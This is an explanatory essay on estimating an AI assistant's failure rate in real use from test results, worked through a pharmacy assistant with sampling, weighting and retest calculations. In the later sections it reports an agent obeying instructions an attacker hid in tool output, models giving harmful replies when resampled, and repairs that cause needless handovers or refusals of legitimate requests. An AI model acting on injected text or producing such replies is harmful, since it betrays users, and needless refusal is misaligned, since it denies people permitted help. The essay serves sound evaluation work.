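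Passengers can be stranded even after a system has correctly called for help. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the city after what police called a "system malfunction". One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Others were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police reported no injuries.

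The pharmacy can avoid a queue of 127 by handing over only high-risk conversations to the pharmacist during an outage, normally one or two an hour, and asking everyone else to telephone or come back later. The testers have to check that the assistant still recognises an emergency without its database. They should also run a drill at three in the morning, without warning the pharmacist. For example, they could send ten invented overdose questions within a few minutes and time how long each one waits for a useful reply. If the assistant tells customers that a pharmacist will join them within two minutes, the testers can check that promise during the drill.

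## Turning results on hard cases into expected failures in use

The pharmacy could convert its outage tests into errors per month because it knew how many conversations an outage affects. The same calculation works for high-risk questions. The assistant made a serious error on 10 of the 500 high-risk questions that the testers drew at random, or 2%. Customers ask about 1,000 such questions a month, so the pharmacy should expect about 20 serious errors a month on them. The exact 95% interval for the error rate is 0.96% to 3.65%, which gives a range of 10 to 37 serious errors a month.

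A manager who mistook the 2% for the overall failure rate would expect 2,000 serious errors a month and probably cancel the launch. Another manager, who had seen only a simple random sample of 3,000 conversations, might not know anything was wrong, because that sample had a 55% chance of containing none of these errors.

### What links a test to real use

The multiplication is valid because the testers drew the 500 questions at random from a part of the traffic whose size they knew. If the test questions have no known relation to the traffic, we cannot use even a perfect result to put an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

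If a system fails on all the inputs that the testers' method of choosing cases never picks, and on no others, it will pass every test, however many they run. In use, it will fail as often as those inputs come up. So if the assistant had made no serious errors on the 500 high-risk questions, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be 0.6% for high-risk questions but still about 99% for all traffic, because the test included no ordinary questions. Everyone expects an assistant that handles overdoses well to get at least some refill questions right, but that expectation rests on a belief about how such assistants work, which the 500 results don't establish.

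Testers can get a useful bound if no kind of input is much rarer in the test than in use. As before, let *Q(t)* be the probability of an input in use and *V(t)* its probability in the test. If *Q(t)*/*V(t)* is never more than some number *c*, then

failure rate in use ≤ *c* × failure rate in the test.

The mixed test described at the start has 500 high-risk questions and 500 ordinary ones, each half drawn at random. Ordinary questions are 99% of the traffic but 50% of the test, so *c* is 1.98. If the system had no failures on the test, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3% for the mixture and therefore about 0.6% for real traffic. In a test with only high-risk questions, *V(t)* is zero for every ordinary question, so no value of *c* is large enough.

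A general resemblance between the test and the traffic isn't enough either. Suppose customers' questions match the test questions except for one in a million, on which the assistant always fails. The two sets would be nearly identical by any measure of average similarity. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves more generally that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures and still differ without limit in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

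Even when the mix of cases is right, test results can still be a poor guide to failures in use, for instance if the developers have already seen the questions. Kaur points out that passing a test must reflect a general property of the system, not familiarity with the test.

Even a precisely calculated probability may not show how often a behaviour will occur in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often 12 models would write extremely long replies. The researchers generated prompts by a random procedure, kept those that produced the longest replies, made variations on them, and repeated the process. They calculated the probability by multiplying together the fractions kept. If three rounds each keep the tenth with the longest replies, for instance, the remaining prompts represent one in a thousand of the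 original kind. But the original prompts were strings of word fragments picked by the procedure, and the estimates changed considerably when the researchers changed the procedure. They describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### Adding up the strata

When the testers know each stratum's share of the traffic, they can combine the results with

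failure rate in use = Σ *W*ₕ · *p*ₕ,

where *W*ₕ is the share of conversations in stratum *h*, *p*ₕ is the failure rate there, and the sum runs over all the strata. The formula follows from counting, since every conversation belongs to exactly one stratum.

The pharmacy's stratified sample also contained 2,500 ordinary conversations. If the pharmacists found no serious errors in these, the overall estimate would be 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0, or 0.02%, the same 20 errors a month. But the upper bound for the ordinary conversations would be 0.12%, and 0.12% of 99,000 is about 119 errors a month, more than the 50 the managers tolerate. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the ordinary conversations, even though all the expected errors come from the high-risk questions.

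The testers sampled the two strata at very different rates. Each high-risk conversation in the sample represents 2 real ones (1,000/500), and each ordinary conversation represents about 40 (99,000/2,500). One serious error among the ordinary conversations would therefore have raised the estimate from 20 serious errors a month to about 60. That error might well come from an emergency that the keyword search had missed and put in the ordinary stratum, such as the boy who ate the red sweets. The testers shouldn't move that conversation to the high-risk stratum after seeing the result, because they drew it from the 99,000 ordinary ones and its weight has to reflect that.

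Strata reduce the number of labels needed most when the cases within each one tend to pass or fail together. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, looked for good ways to form strata when correct answers are hard to get, as when a hospital needs a biopsy to find out whether an image shows cancer. Grouping images by the model's confidence worked very well when the model suited the new data, but badly when it didn't, because its confidence was then unreliable. A hospital that tests a product on its own patients is usually trying to find out whether the model suits them. Grouping by the model's internal representation of each image was more reliable, and needed about half as many labelled images as simple random sampling for the same precision.

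### Weighting individual cases

*Importance sampling* extends this idea from strata to single cases. The failure rate in use is the sum of *Q(t)* · *f(t)* over all inputs, where *f(t)* is the chance of failure on input *t*. Multiplying and dividing by *V(t)* leaves it unchanged:

failure rate in use = Σ *V(t)* · [*Q(t)*/*V(t)*] · *f(t)*.

So the testers can draw *n* cases with the probabilities *V*, give each one the weight *Q(t)*/*V(t)*, add up the weights of the cases that fail, and divide by *n*. The result is correct on average for any *V* that gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the system can fail in use.

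In the mixed test of 1,000 questions, a high-risk question has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and an ordinary one has a weight of 1.98. If the testers count all unsafe answers, including minor ones, they should expect 10 failures in the high-risk half and 0.4 in the ordinary half. The estimate is (10 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.1%, which is the true rate.

The method is right on average over many tests, but the pharmacy will run only one, and its estimate will depend heavily on how many failures occur in the ordinary half. The expected number is 0.4, so about two times in three there will be none. With 10 high-risk failures, the estimate will then be 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. If the ordinary half contains one failure, the estimate will be 0.22%, more than twice the true rate.

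The problem gets worse as the weights grow. If a kind of failure is much rarer in the test than in use, it will usually be absent from the test, and the estimate will be too low. When such a failure does appear, its weight may exceed all the others combined. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and warn that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces plenty of failures. A simple way to limit the weights is to draw part of the test directly from real use. If half the cases come from there, no weight can be greater than 2.

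The weights may also be wrong, especially for rare cases. Suppose the month's log contains one question about a particular brand of heart tablet, and the assistant always gets it dangerously wrong. The best estimate is one such error a month, but the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.03 to 5.6 a month. Narrowing that range would require more months of traffic, because running the test question another thousand times would only confirm that the assistant fails on it.

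The 200 cases that the pharmacists wrote by hand have no weights. The assistant made serious errors on 14 of them, but the testers can't divide by *V(t)*, because a pharmacist who thinks of a question doesn't draw it from a list with known probabilities. Nor can they apply the 7% error rate to the 1% of questions that are high-risk and report 70 errors a month, because the pharmacists chose these cases partly for being harder than typical high-risk questions. The testers can instead take each fault separately and search the log for how often customers ask that sort of question. This gives a rough monthly figure for only the faults they know about.

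Automated searches have a similar problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that importance sampling over a model's inputs requires knowing the exact probability of each input. For the rarest failures, the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero.

### Rare answers to the same question

Importance sampling is easier to apply to a model's answers than to its users' questions. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word fragment and drawing one, so anyone with full access to the model can calculate the probability of any complete answer.

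A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if asked again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful reply when the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each.

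To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples, researchers altered a model's internal activity so that these answers became common. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

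Yang and colleagues estimated even lower probabilities, down to one in a billion, by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare events. Once they had trained the copy, they needed only 128 samples per estimate for events rarer than one in 10 million on the small model GPT-2. In 95% of repeated runs, the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. This takes far fewer samples than direct sampling, but a factor of 16 is a wide margin of error for a decision about safety. The weight for a whole answer is also a product of one ratio per word fragment, so small mismatches build up over a long answer.

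The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that weighting worked best on short pieces of code that could go wrong in only one way. On longer pieces with several kinds of failure, some of which the altered model didn't reproduce, weighting was sometimes far off. Extrapolating from the altered model was more accurate on these longer pieces. Overall, 37 of the paper's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

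All these methods give the failure rate for a fixed question or set of questions. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise rate for one phrasing of the iron-tablet question is therefore weak evidence of the rate for the next parent's phrasing, and the pharmacy would still need a sample of real questions to average over. It would also need access to the model's probabilities, which its supplier may not provide.

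### Driving scenarios and miles

Developers of driverless cars have more reason than most to use weights, because most miles are uneventful. If a driven mile is a series of scenarios in random order, the crash rate is again a sum over types of scenario, where each term is the type's share of real driving multiplied by the car's failure rate in it. Developers can measure the failure rate by staging a scenario a hundred times on a test track, such as a dummy pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, but they need records of ordinary traffic to estimate the scenario's share of real driving.

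*From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017) describes a method of accelerated evaluation that removes uneventful driving and keeps the situations in which the car has to respond. Zhao and Peng estimate that it reduces the test miles needed by a factor of 300 to 100,000, so 1,000 test miles could represent between 300,000 and 100 million miles on the road.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a newer version. At each moment, the simulation identifies the one other vehicle most likely to cause trouble and blends its normal driving with the most critical manoeuvres, so that dangerous manoeuvres become more frequent. All the other vehicles drive normally. Engineers then weight each simulated episode by how likely it would have been in normal traffic.

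Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one real encounter in 10,000. Engineers raise this rate to one in 10 in simulation, and the car crashes in 50 of 10,000 simulated encounters, each time after a dangerous cut-in. They weight each crash by the real cut-in rate divided by the simulated rate, which is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. The estimated crash rate is therefore 50 × 0.001/10,000, or 5 per million encounters. At the real cut-in rate, engineers would have to simulate about 10 million encounters to see 50 crashes.

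The estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency of one in 10,000, so if drivers cut in twice as often, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. When a dangerous episode takes several steps, errors in their probabilities multiply. If the probabilities of five steps are each 20% too low, the result is about a third of the true value (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The method also assumes that nothing goes wrong in the driving it removes, so it would miss failures such as a car braking hard for no reason on an empty road.

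Accelerated testing measures a failure rate. For finding and repairing faults, Zhao and colleagues show that neither testing by miles nor testing by scenarios is always better. An example of their model has 1,000 tests, 50 types of scenario, and a single fault that causes failure in 5% of scenarios of one type. Scenario-based testing with an equal split runs 20 tests of each type and has a 64% chance of revealing the fault. If the affected type makes up 0.1% of real driving, 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from that driving have only about a 5% chance of revealing it. If the type makes up 20%, the random scenarios will almost certainly reveal the fault, while the equal split still has a 64% chance. The fault also causes 200 times as many failures on the road in the 20% case as in the 0.1% case.

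### What simulation error does to the estimate

Most of these driving tests take place in a simulator, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulator matches the road. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated estimate and a real one into three parts: sampling noise from the limited number of simulated tests, sampling noise from the limited number of real tests, and the simulator's bias, which remains however many tests the engineers run.

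In one worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this only to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator. The new version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%), which barely meets the 95% requirement.

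With the approved simulator, the engineers run 50,000 scenarios and find 1,415 near misses. The narrow 95% interval, from 2.69% to 2.98%, covers only the noise in the simulation. If the simulator could be wrong by the 2 percentage points they were willing to accept, the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%.

This kind of check has little value for rare failures. If the engineers were counting deaths instead of near misses, 500 real scenarios would almost certainly include none, so a simulator that could never produce a death would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing quite different failures. They conclude that engineers also need evidence about the simulator's physics and how well it was developed.

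### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Testers sometimes want to know about failures that would occur in a million conversations when they can test only a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates these failures from each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A question may have an elicitation probability of 1% even if the only reply a tester saw was harmless.

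The researchers observed that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. They convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and let *S* be the share of questions with a higher score. Among the highest scores, ln *S* falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies −ln *p* for the worst question by about the same factor.

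Suppose the pharmacy tests 1,000 questions and finds the values in the first two rows below. From the first row to the second, −ln *p* falls by a third. To make the forecast, we assume that it will keep falling by a third with each row.

| Number of questions | −ln *p* for the worst one | Chance that a reply to it contains a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
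| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

The system fails no more than 1% of the time on any test question, but in a month of real traffic, someone is forecast to ask a question on which it fails 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, that figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts this rough can warn a developer of trouble, but they can't show that the pharmacy's assistant makes 40 errors a month instead of 60. The pharmacy would also need to grade several thousand replies to a question to find that it goes wrong 0.1% of the time. The researchers mostly avoided this by calculating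 the probability of one specific harmful text, which misses the same instructions worded differently.

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the test contains the kinds of question that will turn out worst. The second assumption requires at least that the test questions and the questions asked in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed that they do, and studied only what happens when the number of questions grows.

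Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' prompts that a public collection had marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was starting the reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all 11 models, and in one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues had generated each set of questions by giving another model a single instruction, which probably made the questions more alike than those of real users.

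A rare kind of question can cause this error even when the traffic doesn't change. In another Schwarzer and Niekum experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, so the line fitted to its results described only the ordinary attacks. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Similarly, the pharmacy's 1,000 questions could include many about doses but none from a parent whose child has swallowed something, and a line fitted to the dose questions would not predict how the assistant handles that parent's question.

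### How enrichment changes what an alarm means

Enrichment can also make a system's alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). In a study of 1,000 people, half of whom have the disease, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 50, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. In a clinic where 1% have the disease, it correctly flags 9 people in 1,000 and wrongly flags 99, so a positive result is right about 8% of the time. The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, but a much larger share of the people in the clinic are healthy, so more of the positive results are false.

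In general, if π is the share of people who have the disease,

share of positive results that are right = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

The FDA therefore warns that an enriched study gives biased values for this share, and that correcting them requires an estimate of π from outside the study.

The pharmacy has the same problem when the assistant decides which conversations to hand to the duty pharmacist. The testers' set pairs each emergency with a similar harmless question, so half of its cases are emergencies. If the assistant gets 90% of each kind right, nine in ten of its handovers in the test are justified. In a month of real traffic, it would hand over 900 of the 1,000 high-risk conversations, along with 9,900 of the other 99,000. At five minutes each, these 10,800 handovers would take 900 hours, too many for one pharmacist even working day and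 night. The true number of handovers is probably lower, because the harmless questions in the test resemble emergencies and most real questions don't. To estimate it, the testers need to measure how often the assistant hands over conversations needlessly in a random sample of ordinary traffic.

The FDA cautions that clinicians who notice that a study is enriched with diseased cases may read the images differently, which can bias even the measured sensitivity and specificity. They also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. If a device helps most with difficult images, a stress test full of them will exaggerate how much it helps in an ordinary clinic.

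The pharmacists who grade the assistant's answers may react in the same way. A pharmacist who has just found three dangerous answers to overdose questions will read the next answer with great care, but may be less careful by the eight-hundredth refill question. If the testers shuffle the 500 high-risk conversations in with the 2,500 ordinary ones before grading, the pharmacists will at least read both kinds with similar care.

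## Dividing the test effort and retesting after repairs

After the pharmacists find failures, engineers will repair them, so the managers will be deciding whether to deploy a different assistant from the one the pharmacists tested. Because testing hours are limited, the pharmacy should ask which kind of test will lead to a better assistant after the repairs.

Frankl and colleagues studied this question for ordinary software. Most developers believed that looking for bugs was the efficient way to make a program reliable, but there was little evidence for or against this. The researchers compared operational testing, which samples inputs as often as they occur in use, with debug testing, which picks inputs likely to make the program fail. They judged both by *delivered reliability*, which is how rarely the program fails in use after developers have fixed the cause of every failure the tests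 found.

### Failure regions and repairs

The 1998 model is described in terms of *failure regions* rather than faults, because two programmers can fix the same failure by changing different lines of code. A failure region is a set of inputs that a repair changes from failing to working. If the pharmacy's assistant gets questions wrong because it confuses two brands, and one correction fixes all of those answers, those questions are a failure region.

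Each region has a failure rate, *q*, which is the chance that a random input from real use falls inside it. It also has a detection rate, *d*, which is the chance that one debug test does. A region survives *T* tests only if all of them miss it, and it then goes on causing failures at the rate *q*. The expected failure rate after the repairs is therefore

operational testing: Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)^*T*

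debug testing: Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)^*T*

where the sums run over all the regions.

If there is only one region and every test takes the same effort, debug testing is better whenever *d* is greater than *q*. If a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to write and grade a challenge case but only three to grade a logged conversation, *d* has to be more than about five times *q*. With several regions, the result also depends on which ones the debug tests find, because removing a region with a tiny *q* hardly changes the total.

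The model assumes that testers notice every failure, that each repair removes the whole region and breaks nothing else, and that everyone would make the same repair. Frankl and colleagues consider the last assumption unrealistic in many cases, and assume perfect repairs mainly to keep the comparison simple.

### A case for each method

In one of their examples, a program has a large failure region that causes one failure in 1,000 uses and 19 small ones that each cause one in 10,000. Overall, the program fails in 0.29% of uses. The debug testers divide the inputs into 20 groups, with one failure region in each, and test every group equally. In the group with the large region, 5% of the tests hit it, so the testers are good at finding it, but they almost never find a small one.

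| Number of tests | Failure rate after debug testing | Failure rate after operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.226% | 0.250% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The better method depends partly on how many tests the developer can run. Debug testing is better when that number is small, because it soon removes the region that matters most. It then makes little further progress, while operational testing catches up and goes on to remove most of the small regions.

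Debug testers can also find failures without improving the program enough, which Frankl and colleagues call "the debugger's nightmare". In another example, a program has one region with a failure rate of 1% and five with 0.1% each. The developer wants to reduce the total from 1.5% to 1%, which means removing either the large region or all five small ones. The debug testers aim one test at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

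The debug testers find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests. But operational testing reaches the target more often, 5.8% of the time compared with 4.1%, because each operational test has a chance of hitting the large region. Debug testing still leaves a slightly lower failure rate on average, 1.24% compared with 1.44%. A developer who has to meet a limit may therefore prefer a different method from one who wants the lowest average failure rate.

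Zhao and colleagues applied the model to self-driving cars with a single failure region. Suppose the region lies within one of *n* types of scenario, and engineers test every type equally. Scenario-based testing then does better than mile-based testing if that type makes up less than about 1/*n* of real driving, and worse if it makes up more. In the earlier example with 50 types, the threshold is 2%.

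Choosing the wrong method leads to far more failures when the affected type of driving is common than when it is rare. If the type is 20% of driving, 1,000 scenario-based tests leave an expected failure rate of about 0.36%, while 1,000 random scenarios leave almost none. If the type is 0.1% of driving, the random scenarios do worse, but only by about 0.003 percentage points. Measured by failures alone, neglecting the common type is about 120 times as harmful as neglecting the rare one.

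Zhao and colleagues derived these driving results algebraically from invented numbers, as a proof of concept. The results also don't cover the debugger's nightmare, which can occur only when there is more than one failure region.

### Rare faults and costly ones

Adams's IBM data suggest a practical risk that a team will spend most of its repairs on faults that rarely cause failures. Over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, so a team that found faults without regard to how often they caused failures would mostly repair these. Repairing a thousand of them would prevent only as many failures as repairing one fault that causes a failure about once in five years.

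Some of those repairs could make matters worse. Suppose a repair has a 1% chance of introducing a new fault that causes one failure a year. On average it adds 0.01 failures a year, 50 times what it removes by curing a fault that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years. The original fault matters more to a company with many customers, since 5,000 machines running all year would together have about one failure from it.

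Adams's figures come from mainframe software of more than 40 years ago, and a language model's errors don't divide neatly into separate faults. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2020) calls the data set tiny but still one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged by machine use. Without a record of use, a list of faults doesn't show which ones matter.

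Suppose the pharmacy's engineers have time either to repair ten faults that each affect one conversation in a million or to repair a single fault that affects one in a thousand. In a month with 100,000 conversations, the ten rare faults together cause one failure, while the common one causes 100. Repairing the common fault therefore prevents 100 times as many failures as repairing all ten rare ones.

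But suppose the common fault makes the assistant recommend taking a tablet with food when an empty stomach would be slightly better, while each rare fault produces a dangerous answer about an overdose. If the managers consider a dangerous answer 1,000 times as bad, the ten rare faults together do ten times as much harm as the common one, and the engineers should repair them first. A random sample of 6,000 conversations would have only about a 6% chance of including any failure caused by the rare faults.

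Frankl and colleagues' model doesn't account for severity, but they suggest applying it separately to failures at each severity level. For the pharmacy, this means comparing the test methods on serious errors alone, so that repairing many trivial errors can't offset missing an overdose.

### Dividing the hours

A method that produces better programs on average can still leave some very bad ones. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) extended the model from a single program to all the programs a team might have written. Each program could contain up to ten large failure regions, with a failure rate of 0.2% each, and up to 20 small ones, with a rate of 0.002% each. The debug testers were equally good at finding every region, large or small.

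After 16,384 tests, both methods had reduced the average failure rate from 0.236% to 0.026%, but about 10% of the debug-tested programs still had a large region, compared with almost none of the others. After twice as many tests, the debug-tested programs' average failure rate was about a seventh of the others', but 1.2% of them still had a large region. Pizza and Strigini warn that a few examples support only conjectures. Still, the pharmacy will release only one assistant, so a good average isn't enough, and some random testing helps protect against a common fault that nobody thought to look for.

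Counting defects can also lead testers to the wrong part of a system. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2013) works out how to divide 40 tests between two parts of a program, one of which gets 80% of the use. Reliability here is the chance that someone uses the program for a set period without a failure. A plan designed to leave the fewest defects gave a reliability of 47%, compared with 54% for a plan designed to maximize reliability directly.

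Testers never know the shares of use exactly, but modest errors may not matter much. In another of Cao and colleagues' examples, where each part gets half the use, a tester who believed that one part got 62% lost about 3.4% of the achievable reliability. A plan that allowed for any share from 48% to 62% lost only 0.8%. These calculations assume that the tester knows how many defects each part contains, which nobody does in practice.

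Operational and debug testing both have weaknesses, so a developer can use them in turn. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) proposed this in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* to overcome the limits of operational testing when a program has to be highly reliable. The combination delivered better reliability in their probability calculations and simulations. A real team's gain would depend on how well its testers can guess where the failures are.

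Frankl and colleagues' model also suggests that if testers can raise their chance of finding one region only by lowering it for another, a single test should target the region that causes the most failures. As the number of tests grows, it becomes worthwhile to look for smaller regions too.

The pharmacy could follow that order with, say, 400 hours of pharmacists' time, not counting the attack and outage tests:

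1. Spend 50 hours grading 1,000 random conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 200 would almost certainly turn up.
2. Spend 50 hours on challenge cases, including new ones to check the repairs.
3. Spend 300 hours grading 6,000 fresh random conversations after the last repair.

The pharmacists grade the large sample last because its results apply only to the version they grade. If they graded it first and the engineers then changed the assistant, the pharmacy would have a precise failure rate for a version it no longer planned to release.

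### One blended test set

Qi and colleagues, who suggest choosing an AI agent's test scenarios by both frequency and possible harm, would combine the two kinds of case in a single set. They propose picking the set of scenarios, *Q*, with the highest value of

α · coverage(*Q*) + β · risk(*Q*) + η · combination(*Q*) − γ · redundancy(*Q*).

The coverage term measures how much of the range of possible situations the set includes, and the risk term favours situations where a failure would do great harm. The combination term rewards scenarios that combine several difficulties, such as a hostile message during a tool failure. The last term penalises scenarios that resemble each other. The Greek letters are the terms' weights.

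This is a sensible way to choose challenge cases, since it discourages testers from writing the same overdose question 50 times, but it is poor for estimating a failure rate. Most of the pharmacy's traffic consists of similar questions about refills and side effects, and the redundancy penalty would remove many of them. Two careful teams could also choose different values for the four Greek letters, end up with different test sets, and report different failure rates for the same assistant.

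Qi and colleagues also give each chosen scenario a weight when they average the results. If the weights match how often the scenarios occur in use, they treat the average as an estimate of performance in use. But the highest-scoring set isn't a random draw, so weighting can't make up for the situations it leaves out. The researchers also accept that the average is no longer a pure estimate of performance in use if severe scenarios get extra weight. Their experiment used synthetic scenarios, so it couldn't show how well the scheme reflects real use. They say the natural next step is to use deployment logs.

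The pharmacy can keep most of the benefit by using the score to set each logged conversation's chance of selection. Risky conversations would get a high chance and ordinary ones a low chance, but never zero. The testers could then weight the results as described earlier, if they had recorded those chances.

Without that record, they could not work out the failure rate in use. Suppose the earlier test, with 500 high-risk questions and 500 ordinary ones, produces ten failures. If all ten are in the high-risk half, the estimated failure rate in use is 0.02%. If all ten are in the ordinary half, it is about 2%, or 99 times as high. A tester who kept only the total can't tell which estimate is right, and no one can update the estimate when a drug recall triples the share of high-risk questions.

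This requires only an extra spreadsheet column or two, for the stratum and the chance of selection. The testers should also mark the hand-written cases so that nobody includes them in the estimate by mistake.

### Testing again after a repair

Once engineers use a failed test case to make a repair, it becomes training material, even if nobody retrains the model. They may add a line to the assistant's instructions, give it a model answer or write a filter, and then adjust the change until the case passes. Rerunning the case is still worthwhile, since a failure would mean that the repair hadn't worked at all, but a pass is almost guaranteed and shows little about how the assistant handles similar questions.

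Frankl and colleagues point out that the way a tester found a failure can influence the repair, which may then remove only part of the failure region. Suppose the failed case was about a toddler who swallowed iron tablets, and the engineers tell the assistant to call the duty pharmacist whenever a parent mentions iron. The next parent may write that her son has been eating her pregnancy vitamins, which usually contain iron, but the new instruction wouldn't apply because she didn't mention iron.

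So the testers need new cases of the same type, written by someone who hasn't seen the repair. If the assistant used to fail on 20% of such cases, passing 14 new ones in a row would be good evidence of improvement, because an unrepaired assistant would do that only about 4% of the time (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044). Showing that the failure rate is now below 1% would take 299 passes in a row, on cases drawn at random from questions of that type.

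Qi and colleagues' experiment shows how much a retest depends on the choice of cases. They ran an agent built on the model Qwen3-8B through 24 scenarios, and it broke the rules in four. In two of these, it followed instructions an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. The researchers then marked all tool output as untrusted and blocked high-risk actions such as sending messages. When they repeated the same 24 scenarios, the agent broke the rules in one. This improvement is weak evidence, because they had designed the changes around those failures.

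The researchers then applied the same two changes, unadjusted, to 13 other models in 100 scenarios, 76 of them new. Every model's failure score, which gives more weight to severe failures, went down. GPT-oss-120B's score fell from 0.481 to zero, but Qwen3-32B's fell only from 0.462 to 0.443. Many of Qwen3-32B's failures came from users who asked directly for something forbidden, which marking tool output as untrusted doesn't prevent. These results are much better evidence that the changes work beyond the original cases. However, the new scenarios used the same simulated tools as the old ones, and the researchers didn't run the original Qwen3-8B agent on the new ones.

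A repair can also cause new problems, often by making a system too cautious. Qi and colleagues checked for this by counting refusals of legitimate requests, and found none before or after the changes to the Qwen3-8B agent. But only nine of the 24 scenarios tested ordinary reliability, the category that includes such refusals. Even if those nine had been a random sample, finding no refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 28%.

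The pharmacy could easily make its assistant too cautious. If the engineers told it to hand over every conversation that mentioned a child, it would do very well on child overdoses. But if needless handovers rose from 1% to 3% of the 99,000 ordinary conversations each month, the duty pharmacist would have 1,980 more to handle, which would take 165 hours at five minutes each. The testers would never see this increase by testing on new overdose cases, but in a fresh random sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations they should find about 30 needless handovers instead of 10. They can make the comparison more precise by running the old and new versions on the same conversations.

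New serious errors are harder to detect. If a repair introduced 20 a month, a fresh sample of 3,000 conversations would contain none of them about 55% of the time. The pharmacy could therefore fix one dangerous fault and measure the improvement without noticing that the repair had created another fault just as common.

The kind of repair determines how much of the old evidence still applies. Suppose the engineers add ordinary software that blocks any dose above the database's maximum. They can run it over the assistant's replies to last month's 100,000 questions and list every conversation in which it blocks something. If there are 40, a pharmacist can read them all in two hours, and the earlier results still hold for the other 99,960. If the engineers instead retrain the model or rewrite its general instructions, any answer may change, and the pharmacy needs a whole new sample.

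## Deciding whether to deploy

The pharmacy's managers now have results from random conversations, hand-written cases, attack campaigns and outage tests, and they need one decision about the launch. They can reach it in four steps:

1. Check that the evidence fits the named use.
2. Apply the release gates.
3. Add up the expected harm from every source, with its uncertainty, and compare the total with the tolerance.
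4. Choose to deploy, restrict the use, delay for more evidence, or refuse.

To check the fit, the managers identify which results cover each line of their written statement of the named use. If the marketing department has meanwhile decided to launch in Spanish too, they have to leave Spanish out or wait for new tests. They also have to confirm that the testers graded the version that will go live, with the same database and permissions.

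The pharmacy's one release gate is that the system must not disclose another customer's record. None of the 20 attack campaigns produced such a disclosure, so this gate doesn't block the launch, although the result means only that nobody has found a way to cause one yet. If nobody had run the campaigns, the managers should have treated the launch as blocked.

The third step rules out deployment because the managers expect about 60 serious errors a month and tolerate 50. About 20 would occur on high-risk questions and another 40 while the drug database is down. This total excludes the 99,000 ordinary conversations, which could produce up to 119 errors a month even though the sample of 2,500 contained none.

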